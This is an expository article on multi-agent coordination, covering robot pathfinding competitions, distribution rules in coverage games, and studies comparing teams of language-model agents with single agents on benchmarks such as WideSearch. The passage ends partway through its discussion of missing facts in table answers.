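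The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, scores entrants on how many tasks their simulated robots complete before time runs out. The 2026 edition adds random delays, which Chen Zhe (2026), in *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*, compares to mechanical faults and communication problems. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), an AI coding agent searched for programs with high throughput on five problems from the 2024 edition, with at most one second of computing per step.

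A fixed time limit removes the need to weigh computing time against throughput, but a planner gets no credit for being faster than the limit. Choe reports both computing time and throughput for 10,000 agents on six maps. On the warehouse map, a planner called WPPL completed 42.8 goals per step and needed about 1,809 milliseconds of computing per step, while Choe's learned policy completed 42.3 goals and needed 8.4 milliseconds. WPPL is better if only throughput counts, but with a one-second limit it would have to cut its search short.

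Throughput also doesn't show where the robots spend their time. *GRAND* (Gaber, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of assigning tasks to 200 robots on the League's simulator, where each task has two stops. Its scheduler completed 20,752 tasks, compared with 19,781 for one that minimized the total distance between robots and their tasks.

| | Gaber and colleagues' scheduler | Distance-based rival |
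|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20,752 | 19,781 |
| Average time to reach the first stop | 24.0 s | 10.2 s |
| Average time from first stop to second | 70.9 s | 90.6 s |
| Total per task | 94.9 s | 100.8 s |

The rival method got robots to their first stop in less than half the time, but the robots then spent longer between stops. Gaber and colleagues attribute their own method's higher throughput to less congestion. The rival is still better for a manager who needs robots to reach the shelves quickly.

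Throughput can also hide neglected tasks. If new tasks keep arriving, a scheduler can leave one in a remote corner undone all day and still score well by completing easier ones. In a one-off problem scored on makespan, that delay would worsen the score.

### Agents that choose for themselves

The planners discussed so far can control all the robots together. But in a coverage game, each agent chooses a resource using only what it knows, and the group's score is the total value of the resources that at least one agent chose. For example, drones might choose which sections of a wildfire's edge to watch, and a second drone at the same section would add nothing to the score.

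The designer can't choose the agents' actions directly but can choose what each agent tries to maximize. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, studied payoffs of the form

agent's payoff = value of its resource × f(number of agents on that resource)

The function f is the distribution rule. A lone agent gets the full value, so f(1) = 1. If agents on the same resource share its value equally, then f(2) = ½, f(3) = ⅓ and so on. Under the marginal contribution rule, an agent's payoff is what it adds to the group's score, so f is 0 whenever two or more agents are on the same resource.

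Suppose two agents can each choose a resource worth 10 or one worth 4. If agents on the same resource share its value equally, both choose the 10 and get 5 each. Neither switches, because the other resource is worth only 4, so the group scores 10 out of a possible 14. If each agent instead gets its marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds to the group's score, two agents on the 10 would each get nothing. One therefore switches to the 4, and the group scores 14.

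Rewarding agents for their marginal contribution can also lead to a poor group score. Suppose there are two resources worth 10 each. Agent 1 can reach both, but agent 2 can reach only the left one. If agent 1 takes the left one, it has no reason to move, since its payoff is 10 at either. Agent 2 gains nothing by joining agent 1, so it may stay idle, and the group scores 10 out of 20. Equal sharing solves this problem because agent 2 gets a payoff of 5 for joining. That cuts agent 1's payoff to 5, so agent 1 moves to the right one and the group scores 20.

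### Guarantees for the worst and the best outcome

A choice of resources from which no agent would gain by moving alone is a Nash equilibrium. A game can have several, so game theorists use two measures:

price of anarchy = score of the worst equilibrium ÷ best possible score

price of stability = score of the best equilibrium ÷ best possible score

Despite their names, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both better when higher. In the game with resources worth 10 and 4, equal sharing has only one kind of equilibrium, so both prices are 10/14, or about 0.71. In the game with the idle agent, marginal contribution has a price of anarchy of 0.5. Its price of stability is 1 because the best plan is also an equilibrium.

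A designer usually doesn't know which game the agents will face, so Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate what each rule guarantees across all coverage games. With at most two agents per resource, equal sharing guarantees 2/3 for both the worst and the best equilibrium, while marginal contribution guarantees 1/2 for the worst and 1 for the best. The guarantees change when any number of agents may choose the same resource. The table applies Ramaswamy and colleagues' formulas to four rules.

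| Distribution rule | Payoff to each of two agents on one resource | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0% of its value | 50% | 100% |
| A third each for two agents, nothing for larger groups | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| Gairing's rule (2009) | 42% | 63% | 63% |
| Equal sharing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Gairing's rule has the highest possible price of anarchy, 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Even a central computer with full information can't guarantee more in a reasonable time, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. Equal sharing is the best rule for the worst case when at most two agents can meet. With larger groups, its worst equilibrium is no better than marginal contribution's, and its best equilibrium is much worse.

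Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that the conflict affects every rule of this form whose payoff never rises as more agents join. The main reason can be seen from f(2), the payoff for being one of two agents on a resource. To guarantee a price of anarchy of α, a rule needs f(2) to be at least 2 − 1/α. But the price of stability can be no higher than 1/(1 + f(2)). Together these give

price of stability ≤ 1 / (3 − 1/α)

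The limit is 1 when α is 0.5 and 0.75 when α is 0.6. Rewarding agents for doubling up can push a flexible agent toward an uncovered resource, as it did in the game with the idle agent. It can also keep two agents together when they should separate, as it did in the example with the 10 and the 4. The full theorem includes larger groups, which lower the limit further when α is near the top of its range. If a rule's price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e, its price of stability can be no higher than 1 − 1/e.

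Telling every agent to maximize the group's total score still guarantees only half the best score, because in the game with the idle agent, neither agent can raise the total by moving alone.

These guarantees are for the least favorable games, and a rule may do much better in a typical one. They also assume that the agents have time to settle. In *Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games*, Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2021) studied agents that start idle, choose in turn and stop after one round. Marginal contribution guarantees half the best score after that round, and no rule guarantees more after any fixed number of rounds. A rule that guarantees 60% at equilibrium can guarantee at most about 43% after one round. Gairing's rule guarantees nothing after one round, because its worst case gets arbitrarily bad as the number of agents grows. Marginal contribution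 may be the safer choice if resources or their values change before the agents settle. *Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) reports the same steep drop in the short-run guarantee as the price of anarchy approaches 1 − 1/e.

### What one more fact can do

The price of anarchy and the price of stability conflict because each agent knows only which resources it can choose, what they are worth and how many agents have chosen them. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that one more piece of information removes the conflict. Even the worst equilibrium then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score, and the best equilibrium reaches all of it.

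The extra information is the value of the best uncovered resource that the agent could help the group reach, either directly or by displacing other agents. The agent might take over a neighbor's resource so that the neighbor moves to an uncovered one. If no uncovered resource reachable through a chain of such moves is worth more than the best one the agent can reach itself, the agent uses marginal contribution. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

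In the game with resources worth 10 and 4, both agents can reach the uncovered resource worth 4, so they use marginal contribution and one of them moves there. In the game with the idle agent, agent 1 can reach the uncovered resource on the right but agent 2 can't. Agent 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule, which rewards it for joining agent 1 on the left. Agent 1 uses marginal contribution, because it can reach the right-hand resource itself, and moves there. Both games end with every resource covered.

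Other facts are less useful. *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) considers agents that know the maximum number of agents that can choose the same resource. The paper's formula gives a best possible price of anarchy of 66.7% if that number is two, 63.6% if it is three, and about 63.2% if it is large. Knowing the number therefore improves the worst-case guarantee by at most a few percentage points, and a designer who guesses too low can get a worse guarantee than one who plans for the largest possible number.

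Either kind of information may require agents to communicate, and the coverage score doesn't account for that extra communication. Ramaswamy and colleagues leave open whether agents could get the same guarantees with less information.

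## Which tasks reward which kinds of group?

The guarantees that Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated apply to every coverage game, but people setting up a team usually want to know what kind of group will do one kind of work well. Researchers have looked for patterns by running many groups on many tasks, with both simple simulated agents and language models.

### Specialists and generalists

In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues simulated groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. Each group had to find the values of 32 variables that maximized a mathematical function. The agents split the variables equally, so in a group of eight each agent set four.

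An agent with a tie to another agent could take that agent's variables into account. When the group's score was the average of all 32 variables, each agent tried to raise the average of its own variables and those of the agents it had ties to. Meluso and colleagues call an agent with few ties a specialist and one with many ties a generalist. Amir and colleagues used "specialists" to mean agents that put their effort into different tasks from one another. In Meluso and colleagues' study, every agent has its own part of the work, however many ties it has.

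The simulations covered 18 networks, from no ties at all to a complete network in which everyone has a tie to everyone else. The 30 tasks ranged from simple averages to functions with many peaks. Meluso and colleagues graded each task on four kinds of difficulty that come from research on human groups:

- generating, which means finding new solutions that are good
- choosing, which means picking the best of several alternatives
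- coordinating, which means making decisions that depend on one another fit together
- negotiating, which means balancing objectives that compete

A task can be hard in several of these ways at once.

Across all tasks together, network density, the share of possible ties that exist, had an effect of only 0.07 standard deviations on performance. The effects were much larger for particular kinds of difficulty.

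| Kind of difficulty | Dense network | Decentralized network | Long paths between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | +0.87 | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| Choosing | +0.97 | +1.10 | −0.44 |
| Coordinating | +1.60 | +1.84 | −0.94 |
| Negotiating | −0.55 | −0.68 | +0.24 |

Each of these figures is the sum of the estimated effects of the network, the task's difficulty, and the two in combination. Part of the +1.60 may therefore reflect how well groups of any kind do on coordination tasks, rather than the added ties. The contrast between coordinating and negotiating still looks real, because the pattern reverses for long paths, which dense networks lack.

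Meluso and colleagues suggest that ties help with coordination because agents can see what their neighbors are doing and adjust. In negotiation, the same ties may lead agents to settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones. Sparse networks, with a few generalists mediating between specialists, did better on negotiation tasks. More ties did not always improve coordination, however. The complete network did worse on coordination tasks than its density would suggest, and better on negotiation tasks.

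### How far each agent can search

Meluso and colleagues also limited how far an agent could change a variable in one step. The table compares groups of eight that have no ties with those that have every possible tie. Scores range from 0 to 1, and steps are the average number a group took to settle.

| Largest change per step, as a share of the variable's range | No ties | All possible ties |
|---|---|---|
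| 0.1% | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |
| 1% | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
| 10% | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |

With the tightest limit, the generalists scored higher and finished sooner. With the loosest limit in the table, the specialists did. Performance and speed conflicted only at the 1% limit, where both groups are on the Pareto frontier. (Runs stopped after 100 steps, so many of the groups with the tightest limit had not finished.)

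An agent that can make only tiny changes searches a small region where the score rises or falls smoothly. Each tie then helps it tell which direction raises the whole group's score. An agent that can make larger changes faces many separate peaks in the score and has to try different combinations. With no ties, it considers only its own 4 variables, but with every tie it considers 32, so the same amount of computing covers a much smaller share of the possibilities.

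The pattern also held for two other search methods, but it reversed when agents tried one random change at a time and the changes could be large. The explanation therefore seems to apply only to agents that search with a purpose.

These agents are standard optimization algorithms, not language models. They read their neighbors' variables with no overhead and no risk of misinterpretation. A language-model agent uses tokens for every message it writes or reads, so a dense network has more overhead than it appears to have here.

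### Financial analysis and Minecraft

Kim and colleagues measured some of those drawbacks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in the four team arrangements described earlier. This made 260 configurations rather than 270, because one model was no longer available for two benchmarks. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and a whole team had the same maximum number of steps as a single agent.

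| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
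| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, which makes the gains look larger than the losses. On financial analysis, a lead agent raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, independent agents lowered it by 40 points, from 56.8% to 17.0%. Gains and losses like these nearly cancel in the average change over all benchmarks and team arrangements, which was −0.3%.

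The financial questions were easy to divide. One subagent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined what they found. But to make a diorite wall in Minecraft, agents must look up the recipe, then move the diorite into place, then craft the wall. Each step depends on the one before, so almost none of the work can be done in parallel. The teams still assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, which is instant, and to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

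The difference between these two benchmarks comes from whether agents can work on parts of the task at the same time. Complexity doesn't explain it, because financial analysis scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419 on Kim and colleagues' 0-to-1 complexity scale.

### Three measures, three best teams

Kim and colleagues call the measure described earlier, a team's success rate divided by its relative number of turns, coordination efficiency. They also measured error amplification in two ways. For whole tasks, it is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. For traces (the records of what the agents did), it is an estimate, based on token use, of the extra work caused by failures to coordinate, with a single agent counting as 1. The table gives the trace version.

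| Arrangement | Success rate | Coordination efficiency | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Centralized (lead agent) | 46.3% | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 0.074 | 5.1 |

The best kind of team depends on the measure. Decentralized teams succeeded most often, independent agents had the highest coordination efficiency, and teams with a lead agent had the lowest error amplification. Kim and colleagues attribute the low error amplification to the lead agent's checks, which can catch a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer. Their independent agents had no such check.

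Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.18, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and the coordination measures. It also includes products of some of these, which allow one factor to change the effect of another. With each quantity in standard deviations from its average, and the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, the predicted effect of adding agents is

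0.040 − 0.236 × single agent's success rate

The formula predicts that adding agents makes no difference when the single agent's success rate is about 45%, which is 0.17 standard deviations above average. Below that rate, it predicts that more agents help. Above it, the single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordination still adds overhead.

The threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exactly right, the crossing could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it. And the 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues account for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

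They checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it was right in 15. Each combination had only 20 tasks, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and the regression had already used data from both benchmarks. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

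### Testing the rule on customer service

Random variation can distort the search for such a threshold, as Yang and Shi (2026) explain in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* If a single agent has a lucky run, its measured success rate rises and the team's measured gain over it falls by the same amount. A chart of gains against single-agent success will therefore tend to slope downward even if teams help weak and strong models equally. Yang and Shi avoided this by judging each model's ability by its results on other kinds of task.

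A test of the 45% rule used conversations with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The team had a lead agent that spoke to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy, all running the same model. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other.

In two of those combinations the single agent was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. The rule was right about the ten combinations clearly above 45%, but so was the simpler rule of always using a single agent. Yang and Shi could not tell whether the gain declines as models improve, because their estimate of the slope was too uncertain.

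Their team also had a serious flaw. The lead agent couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. A team without this flaw might have done better. With a different simulated customer, the team gained 10 points in the combination that had been a tie.

### Poor predictions that pick the right team

Kim and colleagues' regression explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Yet it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of such configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula based only on the model's capability.

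These results are compatible because choosing an arrangement requires only ranking the options correctly. If the formula predicts 40% for a single agent and 60% for a team, and the true rates are 20% and 30%, both predictions are far off but the choice is correct. The 87% applies only to the kinds of task already in the data, since the left-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks. Predicting success rates on a benchmark the regression had not used was much harder.

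The coordination measures added little to the predictions. A regression with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. Adding everything else raised it by 0.013, much less than the standard deviation of the full regression's R² across parts of the data, which was 0.170.

Neither coordination efficiency (p = 0.733) nor error amplification (p = 0.658) significantly predicted success by itself. If neither had any effect, associations at least this strong would still appear by chance most of the time.

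That doesn't show that wasted turns and errors are harmless. Kim and colleagues used one value of each measure per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so the regression had only five values of efficiency. Arrangements that differ in efficiency also differ in how many messages they send and how much work they duplicate, so their effects are hard to separate. Efficiency is also an awkward predictor of success because its formula includes the success rate.

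Some of the products were significant, including that of efficiency and the number of tools, which had a coefficient of −0.096 (p = 0.002). The negative sign suggests that high efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, though Kim and colleagues take the result to mean that inefficiency hurts teams more on tasks with many tools. On Workbench, which has the most tools (16), the decentralized teams beat the single agent by 5.6% despite their low efficiency. After the correction for similar results within a benchmark, this product is no longer significant, but the product of error amplification and the single agent's success rate still is.

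The coordination measures are therefore more useful as a description of what each arrangement costs than as a formula for choosing one.

### Six team designs against one agent

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six published team designs instead of general arrangements. Their framework, BenchAgent, gives every design the same model (GPT-4.1, from 2025), tools and scoring. They ran each design and a single agent three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks.

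The first accuracy column below pools all the questions. The second, calculated from the study's counts of correct answers, gives each benchmark equal weight.

| Design | Accuracy, questions pooled | Accuracy, benchmarks weighted equally | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 75.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 74.5% | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 69.2% | 4.34 |
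| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 71.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 66.7% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 66.1% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 62.9% | 0.49 |

EvoAgent, which generates its agents with an evolutionary algorithm, beat the single agent by 3.05 points on the pooled questions. The other five trailed it by between 1.71 and 8.76 points. (The June version of the paper weighted benchmarks equally and gave gaps of 2.56 to 11.29 points.)

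Pooling all the questions ranks the systems differently from weighting each benchmark equally. The AIME benchmark of contest mathematics has only 30 questions, so it makes up less than 1% of the pooled score but 10% of the equally weighted one. Over three runs of AIME, the single agent got 44 of 90 answers right and ChatEval got 4. Equal weighting therefore drops ChatEval below LLM-Debate and cuts EvoAgent's lead over the single agent to about 1.2 points.

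Even the designs that are weakest overall may be worth using on particular tasks. ChatEval beat the single agent by 22.25 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. LLM-Debate gained 9.67 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Nearly two-thirds of EvoAgent's pooled lead came from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, where its accuracy was 95% and the single agent's was 78%. On AIME, all six teams did worse than the single agent.

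Teams didn't always use more tokens than the single agent. Jarvis and CAMEL used about a third as many, so both are on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and tokens, along with EvoAgent and the single agent. AutoGen is off the frontier because Jarvis was more accurate and used fewer tokens. LLM-Debate and ChatEval are off it because the single agent was more accurate and used fewer tokens than either.

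### A team that forms during the task

Fu and colleagues also tried a workflow that creates agents as it works on a task. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but used GPT-4.1 like the others. On 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, it did far better than any of the fixed designs.

| | Correct answers | Correct on the hardest 26 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
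| Workflow created at run time | 110 | 18 | 52,985 |
| Jarvis, the best of the six designs | 77 | 5 | 332,286 |
| Single agent in BenchAgent | 62 | 5 | 459,653 |

The workflow also had a different runtime and different limits on execution, so Fu and colleagues report it as a separate case study. We can't conclude from it that teams work best when they can organize themselves around the question. A fair test of the extra agents would need a single agent running in Claude Code under the same conditions.

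Each system also ran only once on GAIA, and the ranking of the fixed designs depended on the model. Jarvis answered 15 more questions than the single agent with GPT-4.1 but 8 fewer with Qwen3-32B. All six designs did worse than the single agent when they used Qwen3-32B.

### Should a team get the same compute as one agent?

"Matched compute" can evidently mean several things. Fu and colleagues set common step limits but let the designs use different numbers of tokens. Kim and colleagues say they matched both the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens. Yet their team with a lead agent had almost the same success rate as a single agent and only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens in total.

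*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools and checkers. A team and a single agent can't be equal on all six at once, so the paper proposes that researchers say in advance which resources they will match. Under its proposed rule, researchers can show that a team is better only if the single agent had at least as much of those resources. They can show that the team is no better if a single agent did as well with no more of them than the team had.

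Suppose a team scores 70% with 10,000 tokens. A single agent that scores 72% with 6,000 tokens makes better use of them than the team does. If the agent instead scores 65% with 6,000, we can't tell which makes better use of tokens, because the agent might have matched the team with another 4,000.

The main reason to match compute is that extra compute often helps without any teamwork. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Six of the nine studies were themselves designed as skeptical audits, so the proportion may be lower across the field.

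Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win when budgets are equal. Agents in a team work from messages, and a message written from some body of information can't tell the reader more about the answer than the information itself does. An agent that has all the information and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only messages. In symbols, if Y is the answer, C the full information and M the messages made from it, then

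I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

They tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens (the tokens a model writes to reason before it answers). The single agent was best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

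The theory assumes that a single agent uses everything it has read. Real models can overlook facts in a long text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents when that happens. The theory also compares a team with an agent that already has all the information. If collecting the information is most of the work, as in the financial questions, several agents may find more of it before a deadline than one agent.

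Dividing information among agents can lower accuracy and use more tokens when one agent could easily hold all of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a small model on short puzzles whose clues all fitted into one prompt. A single agent with every clue solved 92.5% of them, using 777 tokens per puzzle. Five agents that each had some of the clues, and debated, solved 18.2% and used 23,604 tokens. In just 6% of the puzzles, every agent mentioned all the clues it had that some others lacked.

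Giving a team and a single agent the same token budget can still be unfair to the team, because people often use a team to process more tokens in the same time. If a user needs a report in ten minutes, five agents can read far more than one, but an equal token budget removes that advantage. An equal budget tests whether dividing the work gets more out of each token, so testing whether a user in a hurry should pay for more agents requires giving both the same amount of time instead.

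Benchmarks can also make the comparison unfair. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that common benchmarks favor self-contained reasoning problems, which don't test parallel work or the benefit of dividing information among agents. They built a benchmark that tests both. They also found that six systems for designing teams automatically mostly produced something simpler, a loop that runs several attempts and combines the answers.

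However, a team doesn't necessarily save time. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that multi-agent runs took the most wall-clock time of any category despite using a moderate number of tokens. The single agents worked on different tasks, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it does show that a run with a moderate token count can still be slow.

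More tokens don't guarantee a better result. Yang and Shi first gave their customer-service team a budget of about four times as many written tokens as a single agent typically used. They didn't count tokens read, because in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and a limit on the total would mostly have penalized the team for rereading the same prompts. Runs that used up the budget accounted for 74% of the team's average loss.

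Yang and Shi then removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent's success rate was lowest. In one, the team caught up with the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. In another, it wrote 2.6 times as many and still did 10 points worse. In the third, the team had tied with the single agent under the limit and still only tied without it, while writing 2.7 times as many tokens.

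A user with money to spend and little time can also run several copies of a single agent instead of a team. The copies each work on the whole task in parallel without exchanging messages, and together they are a stronger baseline for a team to beat than one agent working alone.

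## When does finding everything conflict with getting everything right?

Working in parallel should help most when a task requires many separate facts, because each agent can collect a share of them. But every extra fact is another chance to make a mistake. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of work. It has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and the answer to each is a table.

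One of Wong and colleagues' questions asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The answer is a table with 533 rows and 2,665 cells. Across all the questions, the average answer has about 940 cells in English and 2,000 in Chinese. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer from memory, or that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. In a trial on 100 of the questions, people took an average of 2.3 hours and used 44 pages per question.

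### From a table to three scores

Each question has a reference table and a key, which is the column or columns that identify a row. For the concerts, the key is the date. Scoring takes four steps:

1. A program reads the answer as a table. If it can't, or if the columns aren't the requested ones, the answer gets zero on every measure.
2. A language model matches different names for the same thing, and the program pairs rows that have the same key. A reference row without a partner is missing, and an answer row without a partner is extra.
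3. The program compares the paired rows cell by cell. Numbers, dates and web addresses have their own rules, and a language model judges cells where the wording can vary, such as the names of venues.
4. The program calculates item F1, which counts cells, and row F1, which counts a row as correct only if all its cells are. The strict success rate counts only tables with nothing missing, extra or wrong.

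OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, publishes its own runs of the benchmark on its *WideSearch* page. In one task, a model had to list abortion clinics near an address in Fresno, California, with county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. It returned three of the six clinics in the reference table, and the only wrong cell was one clinic's Saturday hours.

| | Correct | Returned | Wanted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
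|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 14 | 15 | 30 | 93.3% | 46.7% | 62.2% |
| Rows | 2 | 3 | 6 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |

The answer fails on strict success, and it would also have failed with all six clinics and one wrong phone number.

Wong and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with human graders about 98% of the time. That is good enough for item F1, where a few misjudged cells hardly matter. Strict success is more sensitive to grading errors, because one misjudged cell can cause a perfect table to be marked as a failure. If the disagreements were spread evenly, a table of 500 cells would contain about ten.

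### The average run and the best run

Wong and colleagues ran each system four times on every question and reported both the average and the best of the four. Suppose a system's item F1 on one question is 40, 50, 60 and 100 on its four runs. Its average is 62.5 and its best is 100. Only one run produced a perfect table, so its strict success is 25% on average and 100% for the best of four.

The best-of-four score can change the ranking. Among the seven single agents, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking) came sixth on average item F1, with 48.3, but third on the best of four, with 63.9. OpenAI's o3 fell from third to fifth. Wong and colleagues used the reference answers to pick the best table, so someone without those answers should expect the average score.

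### More correct cells, but not more perfect tables

Wong and colleagues tested each model both as a single agent and as a team in which a lead agent could create subagents to search in parallel. The table gives averages over four runs, with the single agent's figure first.

| Model | Strict success | Item F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 4.5% → 5.1% | 52.6 → 57.3 | 13 → 27 |
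| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 2.3% → 3.6% | 57.9 → 62.2 | 8 → 28 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking) | 2.6% → 2.5% | 48.3 → 54.6 | 22 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% → 2.0% | 51.0 → 57.4 | 7 → 21 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% → 3.0% | 54.4 → 61.2 | 11 → 29 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Non-Thinking) | 1.0% → 2.1% | 49.0 → 52.8 | 8 → 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% → 0.8% | 41.3 → 44.3 | 3 → 12 |

Among single agents, o3 had the highest strict success rate. In 800 attempts each, it produced 36 perfect tables and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 18. Claude still got more cells right on average and had the highest item F1, because o3's results were more uneven. For example, a system that gets one table entirely right and the next entirely wrong has an item F1 of 50 and a success rate of 50%, while one that gets 90% of the cells right in both has an item F1 of 90 and a success rate of zero.

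Language explains much of o3's unevenness. Claude led o3 on item F1 by 2 points in English but by almost 9 in Chinese. On row F1, o3 led overall, 34.0 to 31.7.

For Doubao-Seed-1.6 (Thinking), switching to a team raised item F1 by 6.3 points but left strict success essentially unchanged, with 20 perfect tables in 800 attempts instead of 21. The team also made more than twice as many searches. A developer who looked only at item F1 would call this a clear improvement, but the extra searches would not help one who needed perfect tables.

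All seven teams had a higher item F1 than the single agent, but they made roughly two to four times as many searches, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of searching more. The agents were also deliberately basic. Google's own web-browsing version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the Gemini team on all three averages, with a success rate of 4.3% against the team's 2.0%.

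### Why long tables are almost never perfect

If each of n cells is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect table is

pⁿ

| Cells in the table | 99% of cells right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 2,000 | about 0% | 14% | 82% |

An agent that gets 99% of cells right would have an excellent item F1, but it would complete a 500-cell table perfectly less than once in a hundred attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need to get about 99.86% of cells right. This calculation covers only wrong cells, and a missing or extra row would also make the table fail.

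Real mistakes are not independent. An agent that finds an official list may get every row right, while one that misreads a column heading may get the whole column wrong. If o3's mistakes had been independent, then with an item F1 of about 53 it would essentially never have filled in even a 100-cell table perfectly. It produced 36 perfect tables, so its mistakes were concentrated in the others. For the same average number of mistakes, this clustering produces more perfect tables than the formula predicts.

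Row F1 falls for the same reason as strict success, but less steeply. If 95% of cells are right and mistakes are independent, a row of five cells is entirely right 77% of the time. Jeong (2026) reported an item F1 of 92.8 but a row F1 of only 53.7 on *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark of 228 tables, and found that neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap.

Wong and colleagues also let a single Kimi K2 agent try each question up to 128 times. The best item F1 for each question averaged nearly 80, but fewer than 20% of questions had even one perfect attempt. They conclude that the difficulty is getting all the facts right in the same table, and that individual facts are not especially hard to find.

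People also struggle to produce tables that are both complete and correct. Ten people each worked alone on two of the questions, with any tools and as much time as they wanted. They produced perfect tables for 20% of the questions, with an item F1 of 82.4. Wong and colleagues report that several people who check one another's work can reach nearly 100%.

### Missing facts were the bigger problem

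For any one table, recall divided by precision equals the number of cells returned divided by the number wanted. In the clinic example, both ratios are one half. If recall is lower than precision, the table therefore has too few cells.

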